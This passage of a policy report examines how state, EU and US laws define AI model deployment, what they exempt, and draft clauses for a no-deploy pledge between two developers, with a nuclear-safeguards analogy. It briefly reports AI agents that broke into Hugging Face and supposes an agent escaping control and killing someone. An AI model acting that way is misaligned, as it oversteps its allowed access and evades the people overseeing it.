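| White House commitments (July 2023) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Testing comes before "release", which is undefined; reports are for public releases only |
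| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered | "Develop or deploy ... at all", but each company sets its own thresholds |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Reported terms concern company oversight, not who may have a model |

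## How laws define deployment and whom they exempt

Most company policies leave "deploy" undefined, but legislators have had to define it because their laws carry fines. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, which covers all three of B's outside customers. A and B could copy it into their agreement almost unchanged. But the laws impose much lighter duties than a no-deploy pledge. They mostly require the developer to publish some documents and send others to the state, and none of them lists customers that a developer may not supply.

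### The definition in California

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Because the threshold is based on calculations rather than abilities, a smaller model built for one dangerous task can fall outside the law.

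Deploying a frontier model means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition does not require public release or payment, so a free trial for a single bank counts as much as a worldwide launch. The customer does not need to hold the weights, because sending prompts to B's servers is a use.

The California Legislature did not define "third party", which leaves some cases unclear. Wiz, the security company that used Gemini 4 Argon before its public release, belongs to Google. The law defines affiliated companies but uses the term only to add up a developer's revenue. Google could argue that a subsidiary is part of the developer, and a critic could answer that Wiz is a separate company serving outside hospitals. A cloud company that hosts a model for others is more clearly a third party. If B delivers its model to Amazon,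 deployment may therefore happen that day, before any agency or bank has sent a prompt.

Under a separate exception, a developer does not deploy a model by giving it to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The UK institute's simulated attacks with GPT-6 Astra easily fit this exception. Project Glasswing probably does not, because its partners mainly wanted to repair their own software.

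The Pentagon's acceptance tests of new Claude models are harder to classify, but under the statute's wording they are evaluation. The exception does not depend on who benefits from the test and has no time limit, so B could keep a model in testing on a classified network for months before it counted as deployed under the law. B would also be the first to judge the primary purpose, and its judgment would face a challenge only if the state attorney general sued.

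### What a Californian deployment sets off

A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can instead publish the same information in a system card.

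Read literally, this stops B from secretly supplying a new model to even one bank, because B must publish a report on the model, though the report need not mention the bank. A developer that waited three months to announce a new government model above the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov in 2025, would now have to publish a report at the start of that period, unless an exemption for federal work applied.

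However, the duty applies to each new model or "substantially modified version", not to each new customer, which leaves a large gap. Once B has published a report on a model, it can add the intelligence agency, the bank and the 50 firms one by one without publishing anything more. The legislature did not say how much change is substantial, so a developer could argue that a version that only refuses less often is the same model. The report also omits restrictions agreed with a single customer, because they do not apply generally.

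Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company reviews risks when it decides to "deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. Because of how the law defines "deploy", a framework that covered only public launches would be incomplete. This may matter for company policies that use the terms "publicly deployed" or "external launches".

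This duty to comply could give a pledge some legal force. If B wrote its no-deploy pledge into its published framework and then supplied the agency anyway, it would break state law as well as its promise to A. The fine could reach $1 million per violation, which is small beside a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. B could also avoid the violation by changing the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

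A pledge might have some legal force even outside the framework. California forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. If B announced that it was holding a model back because of the danger of cyberattacks while 50 firms were using it, the attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading. B would reply that it meant only public release, and the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That defense would be harder to make if the pledge named the forms of access it covered.

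### Federal customers under California's law

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If the intelligence agency's contract forbids B from disclosing that the model exists, B need not publish the report. Because the agency helps draft the contract, it can in effect create this exemption itself.

The clause is narrow. A contract that says nothing about secrecy does not conflict with a duty to publish, and the clause covers only contracts with the developer itself. On a strict reading, an agency that got B's model through a cloud company could not rely on the clause, because its contract would be with the cloud company. A court would probably not order disclosure of a classified program on that ground, but the wording favors it. The clause does not cover contracts with banks, state police forces or foreign governments.

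B can also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Because this provision covers redactions in a published document, it lets B black out a paragraph about military uses but does not clearly let B omit the whole report.

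The definition of catastrophic risk contains a further exemption, for "lawful activity of the federal government". The definition otherwise covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. B could therefore leave out of its published risk summary any harm that an agency might lawfully do with the model. If an AI agent escaped control during such work and killed somebody, B would still have to report it, because the law lists such incidents separately.

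### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* lists the new text's effective date as January 1, 2027.

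An earlier New York State Senate text defined deploying as using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to one or more third parties. Under that definition, B's own engineers would have been deploying the model every time they used it for real work. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the developer's own use and adopts California's definition word for word, including the exception for evaluation, so it no longer covers B's fifth case.

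New York's short list of exceptions covers universities in the state that do academic research on AI and a public research consortium called Empire AI. It has no exception for federal contracts, so B would have to rely on redactions, which New York allows on the same grounds as California, or argue that federal secrecy law overrides New York's law. Lawful federal activity again falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

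The act's geographic limit may exempt more deployments than any of these exceptions. The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. It might not cover a model that B trained in Texas and supplied to an agency in Virginia, but it would cover one supplied to a Manhattan bank.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect on the same day as New York's act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds the word "researching" to the exception for testing, so access for researching a frontier model is not deployment either. The research has to be about the model itself, so the exception would cover a university that received B's model to study how such models behave, but not a hospital that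 used it to study cancer.

Illinois also goes further than the other two states by requiring outside audits. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, including whether it has published the required transparency reports. The auditor may see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, but the developer can insist on confidentiality and on review at its own offices. To confirm that no report is missing, an auditor would have reason to ask which models had gone to outside customers. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of the findings.

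All three laws bind developers, not the companies that distribute their models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms that only use, license or host other companies' models are not frontier developers in New York. A cloud company that supplies another company's model to an agency does not have to report on it to the state. Governments that train their own models also appear to be outside the New York and Illinois acts, since both define a developer as a "person" and limit that term to private individuals and nongovernmental organizations.

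### The European Union's three terms

The EU AI Act follows European product law and has separate names for the steps by which a product reaches its users.

- **Making available on the market** means supplying an AI system or a general-purpose AI model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays.
- **Placing on the market** is the first time that somebody makes the system or model available in the EU.
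- **Putting into service** means supplying an AI system "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use" in the EU, for its intended purpose.

The word "deployer" can be confusing here because in the EU act it means the organization that uses a system. In B's second case, the bank is the deployer and B is the "provider".

None of the three terms requires an offer to the public. If B supplies a model to one bank in Frankfurt, it has placed the model on the market. This is true even if B installs the model on the bank's own machines, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers list copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as an example of placing it on the market. But if the 50 vetted firms and the agency are all American and use the model only in the United States, B has not placed it on the EU market.

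The act distinguishes a model, which is the trained core, from a system, which is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or a coding tool. Only a system can be "put into service", so the term does not obviously cover a developer whose own staff use a bare model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that the "own use" wording still suggests the act covers internal systems, and that a model comes under the act once the developer builds it into a system. They regard the main exception, for systems made solely for scientific research, as narrow.

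However, a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the act) exempts a provider from the duties on models when it uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Whether this exemption covers B's fifth case depends on what B's staff did with the model. A government test before launch is a simpler case, because the act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market.

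### The European exclusion for military and security uses

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption covers any type of organization, so it applies equally to a defense ministry and its private contractors. The act still applies to law enforcement systems, even when the government department using them also has an intelligence branch.

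Because of the word "exclusively", the exemption does not fully cover a model that also has civilian customers. Suppose B supplies one system to the French armed forces and a French bank. Under another recital, a system with both an excluded and a civilian purpose is within the act, so B must meet its duties as a provider, but the armed forces' own use remains outside. If B had first sold the system only to the military, later civilian use by an aid organization would bring it under the act.

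Supplying a model only for military use is therefore exempt. A civilian sale triggers B's duties but does not allow inspection of the military use. This gives developers some incentive to keep a separate government version, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov in the United States, although Anthropic designed that version for American customers and gives other reasons for it.

The exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. If B delivered only a model to an intelligence service, which then built its own software around it, a literal reader could argue that the duties on models still applied. B would have a strong counterargument, since the act also leaves national security to the member states, but the question appears to be untested.

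### Federal rules in the United States

No federal statute defines the deployment of a frontier model. The closest general measure is a June 2026 executive order, which provides for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before a model's public release.

The order uses public release as its reference point. A review could fit in before the launch of a model like Gemini 4 Argon or GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which reached the public 13 days after their first outside customers. If B supplies a model only to an agency and a few firms, there is no launch, so the order's 30 days would have no natural start or end. B could still volunteer the model, and the government might well ask to see it. But a model too dangerous to release could avoid a review that a safer model intended for public release would go through.

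A government agency that is the customer would know about the model even without a review. If a review is meant to keep the government informed, this partly serves that purpose, but an agency that wants a capable tool is a poor substitute for an independent examiner. If a bank had a private copy, the government would not learn of it even in this way.

The Commerce Department's June 12 order to Anthropic applied to the restricted deployment of Mythos 5 because export controls depend on who receives the technology. But the order concerned only one company and its foreign users, and it created no general duty to report new models.

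A broader proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has been before Congress since September 2025. Kwon and Casper found that its enforcement provisions would apply only when a developer released a system externally. Officials could demand code, data and weights, but they would already have to know which company to investigate. Supplying a model to a bank or an agency would probably count as an external release, but regulators would find it harder to notice than a public one, because customers bound to secrecy produce few outside signals such as user reports and press coverage.

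### Apollo Research's review, applied to restricted deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 Apollo Research paper by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. It found that in most of these texts "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some explicitly included a developer's internal use.

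The review was about models that never leave the company and did not set out to test B's first three cases, but its conclusion holds up better for those cases than for internal use. California, New York and Illinois all adopted their current definitions after the review, and all three count supplying a model to a single outside customer as deployment. None counts internal use, and New York removed wording that would have done so. European law also counts supply to a single customer, as long as the customer is in the EU and outside the military exclusion.

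The finding is weaker as a guide to what a developer must do. Stix and colleagues asked whether the texts could cover internal use "under specific interpretations", which a regulator or court might not adopt. A law can also combine a broad definition with a broad exemption. In California, the intelligence agency is plainly a third party, but its contract may cancel the duty to publish. The table shows whether each text counts B's five cases as deployment or its nearest equivalent, and notes the main exemption.

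| Text | 1. Intelligence agency | 2. Bank, own machines | 3. Fifty vetted firms | 4. Government test | 5. Own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, but duties give way to a conflicting federal contract | Yes | Yes | No | No, though separate duties apply |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, with redactions for national security | Yes | Yes | No | No, though separate duties apply |
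| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes, with redactions for national security | Yes | Yes | No | No, though separate duties apply |
| EU AI Act, for customers in the EU | No, if the use is exclusively for national security | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Depends on the use |
| June 2026 executive order | No | No | No | No | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Probably | Probably | Probably | Unclear | No |

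### What the public sees and what only a regulator sees

The state laws require a public report when a developer deploys a model to outside customers, but only confidential reporting on use by its own staff. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois. All three states exempt them from public records requests.

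Neither reporting route covers a secret outside deployment well. If a federal contract blocks the public report in California, the law does not require B to give the state the same information confidentially. State officials might then learn more about a model that B uses only internally than about one that B has given to an intelligence agency. If B's staff also used the second model, the quarterly summary could still mention it, but B would have to report only the risks of that internal use.

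Developers must also report serious incidents to the state. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The requirement covers incidents at a customer's site, but the deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the incident. On a classified network, where the developer cannot monitor its model, it might learn of an incident late or never. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on such risks if they report breaches, which could matter where the official reports leave something out.

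The European system gives the regulator more information and the public less. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model crosses, or is sure to cross, 10^25 training calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. On request, the provider must also hand over technical documents that include the release date and distribution methods. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories to the code of practice that accompanies the act also write a detailed report when they place a model on the market, whereas the main document for internal systems is a high-level safety framework.

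| Law | Published | Sent to a regulator | No general duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework; a report on each new or substantially modified model | Summaries of internal risk; serious incidents | Customers' names and number; contract terms; further customers for the same model |
| New York | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of the developer's owners and contacts | As in California |
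| Illinois | Reports on models from 2027; safety framework and redacted audits from 2028; a list of registered developers | As in New York | As in California, though an auditor may ask |
| EU | Summary of training content; list of models with systemic risk | Notice of crossing the threshold; risk reports; serious incidents; technical documents on request | Customers' names; exclusively military or national security systems |

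## Whether governments and vetted partners should be exempt from a pledge

Hardly any of the laws and company policies would stop B from supplying the intelligence agency, the bank or the 50 firms, as long as B published the right documents and had safeguards it considered adequate. A and B would have to decide in their own agreement whether to exempt any of these customers, so that B could supply them during the six months.

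### How restricted deployment affects the three aims

Restricted deployment weakens a pledge least when the pledge is meant to prevent misuse. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger of a model helping with chemical or biological weapons arises when large numbers of people have the model without safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal it barely change the risk. The same reasoning would apply to 50 vetted firms if only a few people at each could use the model. It doesn't apply to an intelligence agency, where one skilled team could do a great deal of damage.

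Harm from the model's own actions depends less on the number of users. Anthropic's July 2026 policy associates this risk with AI systems that people rely on heavily and that can reach sensitive assets. A bank's payment systems and an agency's networks are examples of such assets. If B cut the number of users by 99%, this risk would fall by far less than 99%.

Exemptions most undermine the aim of easing the race, because B gains customers while A waits. Companies can therefore accept some exemptions if they worry mainly about misuse, but almost none if they worry mainly about the race.

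### The case for exemptions

Developers mainly argue that defenders need strong models before attackers get them. Anthropic gave this reason for Project Glasswing, and Google gave a similar one when it limited Gemini 4 Argon to security experts. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Under a pledge without exemptions, the Glasswing partners would have had to look for flaws with weaker tools.

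One reply is that B could scan the software itself and send the results to the software's owners, as Anthropic did before it announced Glasswing. No outsider would use the model. This would work well for open-source software, which anyone can read, but a bank is unlikely to hand over its private code. B's staff also could not check the software of 200 organizations as fast as those organizations can. Alternatively, B could give defenders free access to the model during the six months. That would remove most of the revenue, but B would still benefit from having signed them up.

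How urgently defenders need access depends on who has joined the pledge. If every developer able to build such a model has promised to withhold it, attackers can get one only by theft or by breaking into a restricted program, and defenders can probably wait. If only A and B have joined, a third company may release a comparable model next month, so each week of early access helps defenders.

Testing is a much less controversial reason for an exemption. Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. If they worked from documents alone, they would depend on the developer's own tests, and the British institute's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest how much those can miss. The main worry is that a developer will call a commercial trial a test, so the pledge needs a narrow definition of testing.

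Another argument for exempting governments is that they will not accept limits on their own security, as Hegseth made clear to Anthropic. This predicts government behavior well, and it may mean that a pledge without the exemption would never come into force. But an agency's use of the model could still be unsafe. A pledge also binds only the companies, so the state can still train its own models or buy from C.

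Governments have been willing to limit other people's access to AI models. Exempting "customers approved by the government" would make the GPT-5.6 Sol arrangement, which Representative Trahan objected to, part of the pledge.

Finally, a developer can monitor a small set of known users more easily than the public. Anthropic's lighter safeguards for trusted users rely on this. It works only where the developer can see what those users do, so an exemption on these grounds should depend on where the model runs rather than on the customer's reputation.

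### The case against exemptions

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Critics of exemptions can make a similar argument, because an exemption could let the developer most willing to sell to agencies and large firms gain on the others in the pledge. Anthropic does not draw this conclusion, and it supplies both kinds of customer. OpenAI's conduct suggests that the temptation to make such sales is strong, since it supplied Sol to government-approved customers while saying that it did not want that arrangement to last.

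Supporters of exemptions can reply that these gains are small compared with those of a full launch. That was probably true of the 13 days before Sol's public release, but the argument is less convincing for the Mythos models, which partners have used since the spring.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry imply that a state may also be the most dangerous user. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong case that no user, "including those backed by top-tier states", becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. In 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. A government that regards a model as a weapon may want it for that reason. AsiaOne reported that David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of advisers on science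 and technology, said Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks was mocking the company, although he conceded that there was "some truth to it".

Anthropic chooses the agencies it serves carefully, partly by how much democratic oversight they are under. A company can sensibly apply that standard to its own customers, but it is hard to write into an agreement with rivals. If A is American and B is Chinese, each will probably regard its own government as legitimate and the other's as a threat, so an exemption for "trusted governments" would in practice exempt both.

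Refusals and monitoring are weaker in closed settings such as Claude Gov's, so the agency would have to detect misuse itself. It may well do this competently, since it has its own logs and its own reasons to catch a rogue employee. But A would be relying on the good conduct of an organization that had promised it nothing.

The last objection is that a model can cause harm through its own actions even if it has few users. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customers. Cooperative partners can help by noticing odd behavior early, which is a reason to let a few of them try the model on harmless work but a poor reason to connect it to a bank's live systems.

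### Paragraph 14 of the nuclear safeguards agreement

Diplomats faced a similar question about fifty years ago, when they decided how far nuclear inspections should reach into military activities. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to bombs. But the treaty does not forbid other military uses, such as submarine reactors. According to the Vienna research center VCDNP (2023), the committee that wrote the standard safeguards agreement therefore included a procedure for taking material out of safeguards for such uses.

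Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972) sets out the procedure for taking nuclear material out of safeguards. The state must tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that the use does not conflict with any earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes. It must also make clear that nobody will use the material to make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives while safeguards are off.

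The state and the IAEA then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material and of any exports. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful nuclear activity. The IAEA must agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting. It doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

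Carlson (2021), who used to run Australia's nuclear safeguards office, points out that the ban on weapons covers all the nuclear material in such a country, but the IAEA may not be able to check the fuel in naval reactors. It might then be unable to verify that the country had kept its promise not to use that fuel in weapons.

As of November 2026, no country had completed an arrangement under the paragraph, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*. Australia may be the first. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact with Britain and the United States, it plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. *INFCIRC/1213*, a critical paper circulated by the IAEA, projects that their reactors will use four tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 bombs. The IAEA does not necessarily share the views in such papers. IAEA *INFCIRC/1293*,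 a summary of a 2025 panel discussion, objects that the transfer would take place outside safeguards and could damage the credibility of the whole system.

The three governments answer that the IAEA will still be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear activity (Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). They have also agreed that no nuclear material will go to Australia until the arrangement is in place, the Mission said in another statement. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or produce nuclear fuel for the program, a commitment the EU noted in its *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11* (EEAS, 2026).

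Brazil is designing its own submarine reactor, fueled by low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. The project comes under an equivalent provision, Article 13 of an agreement Brazil shares with Argentina. Brazil has already made the two declarations, which the IAEA's *GOV/INF/2024/13* (2024) quotes. Since 2022 it has been negotiating "special procedures" that would let the IAEA confirm that no material is missing without exposing Brazilian technology. Brazil's delegation to the NPT Review Conference, in its *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), argued against a single model for all countries because each has its own legal framework.

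Governments also disagree about who should approve an exemption. In November China argued that all the IAEA's member states should decide how the agency monitors the fuel for South Korea's planned submarines. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate such arrangements, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. Britain had answered a similar Chinese complaint about AUKUS in September. Its foreign ministry said in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* that the IAEA's governing board would receive Australia's arrangement once the negotiators had finished it. An InDepthNews commentary noted that each case affects the next and named South Korea as a likely follower. South Korea asked to begin its own talks this September.

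### What A and B could take from the precedent

The most useful feature of paragraph 14 is that it requires a state to disclose a military use without giving its details. The state reports how much material it has taken and promises not to use it for certain purposes, but doesn't have to describe its submarines. B could likewise tell A that an agency has the model, which version it has, and how many people may use it, without saying what they use it for.

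AUKUS sensibly requires the arrangement to be in place before the fuel is delivered. A senior South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. A pledge could similarly require B to give notice before it delivers anything.

However, Brazil has been negotiating for four years. At that pace, a six-month pledge would end before A and B had agreed on a first arrangement, so they would have to write the procedure in advance and make it automatic.

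A model is also a harder case than reactor fuel. Paragraph 14 suspends the checks but leaves the ban on nuclear weapons in force, whereas an exemption from a no-deploy pledge would lift the ban itself, because supplying the agency is what B has promised not to do. To copy paragraph 14 faithfully, A and B would have to keep some prohibition on the exempt customer, such as a ban on using the model to attack civilian networks.

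Reactor fuel is also in one place at a time, so a state can't burn it in a submarine and put the same uranium in a bomb. Model weights can be copied, so the agency may still have a copy after it returns a model to B. Resuming the pledge would mean very little unless the agency deleted that copy.

### Four draft clauses

The four clauses below are alternatives. In each, a covered model is any version of a model above the agreed capability, including a government version. None of them restricts use by a company's own staff, because staff need to run a model to study or repair it. If A also wanted to limit internal deployment, it would have to ask for that separately.

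- **No exemptions.** "During the pledge period, no party will let anyone outside the company use a covered model for any purpose. This includes governments."
- **Testing only.** "A party may let an outside body use a covered model in order to test it and report the findings. The model stays on machines that the party can switch off. Access ends after 60 days, and the tester makes no other use of the output."
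- **Named customers with notice.** "A party may supply a customer that it has named to the other parties at least 14 days earlier. The notice states the version, the form of access and the largest number of users, but not the purpose. The exemption ends if the customer passes the model, or a service built on it, to anybody else."
- **A ceiling.** "A party may supply outside customers as long as no more than 5,000 people use its covered models in any month and the models produce no more than 10 billion tokens for them. People who use a product built on a covered model count as users."

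A clause with no exemptions is the simplest to apply, since a single outside user proves a breach. But it rules out the independent tests A and B would use to judge whether the model was safe to release after the six months.

The testing clause corrects that. It requires tests to run on B's machines, because under the Pentagon's process for accepting new models, the model is already on the customer's network when the tests finish. This would be awkward for a government tester that refuses to send secret questions to B's servers. The parties could let such a tester run its own copy of the model if it agreed to delete the copy afterward.

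Naming customers to a rival would give A a list of B's best customers, and competition law may also be an obstacle. The notices might have to go to a neutral body that tells A only the number and type of customers. An intelligence agency may not want even that much known. In nuclear safeguards, the state that wants secrecy makes the declaration itself and can decide how to word it, whereas B would be declaring somebody else's secret. It is also unclear how anyone could check these notices.

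Any of the clauses would also need to cover the case where a government orders a party to supply a covered model, as Hegseth threatened to do. Each party could promise to tell the others if it can no longer comply, without giving the reason. If B received a secret order, it could then notify A without disclosing the order, and A would know it was free to reconsider.

### A ceiling in numbers

A ceiling is hard to set because a small number of firms can have many users. If, for illustration, each of B's 50 firms had 2,000 staff and gave all of them access, B would have 100,000 users. The ceiling therefore has to count people, and a ceiling of 5,000 would allow an average of 100 at each firm.

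Limiting the number of users greatly reduces expected misuse. If one user in 10,000 would abuse the model, 100,000 users would include about ten abusers, while 5,000 users would include an average of 0.5, or a 39% chance of at least one. Vetting should lower that chance, but even a low cap on users does not make misuse unlikely without some monitoring.

Limiting the number of users does much less to prevent harm from the model's own actions, because one person can start many agents. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one task out of a million. If 100,000 people each give it one task a day, they start 12.5 million tasks over six months (125 working days) and should expect 12 or 13 serious incidents. If 5,000 people each give it 20 tasks a day, the number of tasks and the expected number of incidents are the same. The draft clause therefore also limits output.

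A limit on output also limits revenue. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.2, 10 billion tokens a month would bring in $400,000, or $2.4 million over the pledge period, plus whatever customers paid for input. That is little more than 1% of the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon agreement. But B could avoid this by charging a large fixed fee, so companies worried about the race would want to limit payments too.

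B can count users and tokens only where it receives the usage records. If the model runs on a classified network or the bank's own machines, B would have to ask the customer for the figures.

### The five cases under each clause

| Clause | 1. Intelligence agency | 2. Bank, own machines | 3. Fifty vetted firms | 4. Government test | 5. Own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemptions | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach | No breach |
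| Testing only | Breach, even if B calls it an acceptance test | Breach | Breach | No breach, if the tester only reports | No breach |
| Named customers with notice | No breach if B can name the agency; secrecy rules may prevent that | No breach after notice | No breach after 50 notices, unless a firm resells the model | No breach after notice | No breach |
| Ceiling of 5,000 users and 10 billion tokens a month | No breach if the agency's use fits, but B can't measure it | No breach if the bank's use fits; B needs the bank's figures | Breach at 100,000 users; no breach at 100 people per firm within the token limit | No breach; counts toward the ceiling | No breach |

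The testing clause is the best of the four for two companies whose main goal is to stop racing. It keeps the outside examination both need without giving either company a customer. It would delay defenders somewhat, but B could make up part of the delay by having its own staff scan public software.

If the companies care mainly about misuse, a ceiling plus notice seems better. The ceiling would let security teams at 50 organizations use the model without opening it to their entire workforces. The pledge should also require the model to stay on servers where B can monitor it, which would exclude the bank's own machines and most classified networks.

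The agency is likely to be the sticking point whichever clause the companies prefer. If their governments insist on an exemption, a narrow one modeled on paragraph 14 is better than a general exception for "national security". B would declare the version and the number of users before delivery, and the agency would promise not to use the model on certain targets and to delete it on an agreed date. A would still have to trust an agency it could not inspect, but it would know that the exemption was in use and could decide whether to keep waiting.

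## How rivals and the public learn of a restricted deployment

B might leave a customer out of its notices, or the agreement might not require notices at all. A would then have to rely on public sources such as announcements, procurement records, lawsuits and leaks. Most of these are slow, and a six-month pledge can expire before the deployment becomes public. They also tend to identify the customer but not the model, and A needs to know both if the pledge covers only models above a threshold.

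### What developers, customers and cloud companies publish

Most known restricted deployments became public because the developer announced them, which let the developer choose the date and what to leave out. Anthropic announced Claude Gov when agencies were already using it, and OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers that got GPT-5.6 Sol first. Even a quick announcement can reveal little. OpenAI reportedly finalized its agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, 2026, and published a blog post defending it the next day. The post described limits on domestic surveillance, but the public could not check that description against the contract.

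Customers also reveal restricted deployments, usually when they want credit for having a new tool, as Cognition did with GPT-6 Astra. A bank has less reason to do this, and its contract may forbid it to name the developer in public. Employees are less discreet. According to Poulson, who writes the newsletter All-Source Intelligence, OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. He found only one person discussing the contract, in a LinkedIn post.

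Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish catalogs of the models they host and the regions where each is available, including government regions. A's engineers could check these pages every week for new entries. But the catalogs list models that many customers can order, so a private instance for one bank might not appear, and much of the documentation for classified regions is open only to cleared customers.

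FedRAMP's public list shows which agencies have authorized each approved cloud service. But a search for the developer's name can miss a service listed under another company. For example, a search for Anthropic might miss Claude for Government, which is listed under Palantir. The list also leaves out approvals for classified networks.

### Africa Command's purchase through Microsoft

Government purchasing documents can reveal a customer that neither side has announced. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) drew on a document dated September 30, 2024, from US Africa Command, which oversees American military operations across most of Africa. In it, the command explained why it wanted to buy cloud services directly from Microsoft, without considering other sellers, under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion Pentagon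 cloud computing program.

AFRICOM wrote that only Microsoft's Azure cloud could meet its needs and listed "OpenAI tools" among the features it considered essential. It argued that without them, its staff would struggle to analyze large amounts of data and might make decisions too slowly. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides the Pentagon's networks, approved the request.

The document identifies the buyer, the seller and the approximate date. It gives only an upper limit on the value, $15 million, because the exact price is blacked out. It contains little about how AFRICOM would use the tools. It was marked for government staff and contractors only, and The Intercept did not explain how it obtained a copy.

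An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company "does not have a partnership with US Africa Command" and referred questions to Microsoft. The denial was consistent with the purchase, because AFRICOM was buying from Microsoft.

AFRICOM probably did not get an unreleased model. Microsoft had been selling GPT-4 to defense customers since June 2023, when the model was already public, so the purchase would not have breached a pledge about new models. But the paperwork for a cloud services order that included an unreleased model could look much the same, because the buyer is paying for a platform whose models change.

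### Contract notices and spending data

The Defense Department publishes a daily list of contracts worth at least $7.5 million, and OpenAI's 2025 award of up to $200 million appeared there. The notice described the purpose in one sentence and did not name a model. Smaller awards usually appear only on USAspending.gov, where anyone can search federal contracts by company, agency and date.

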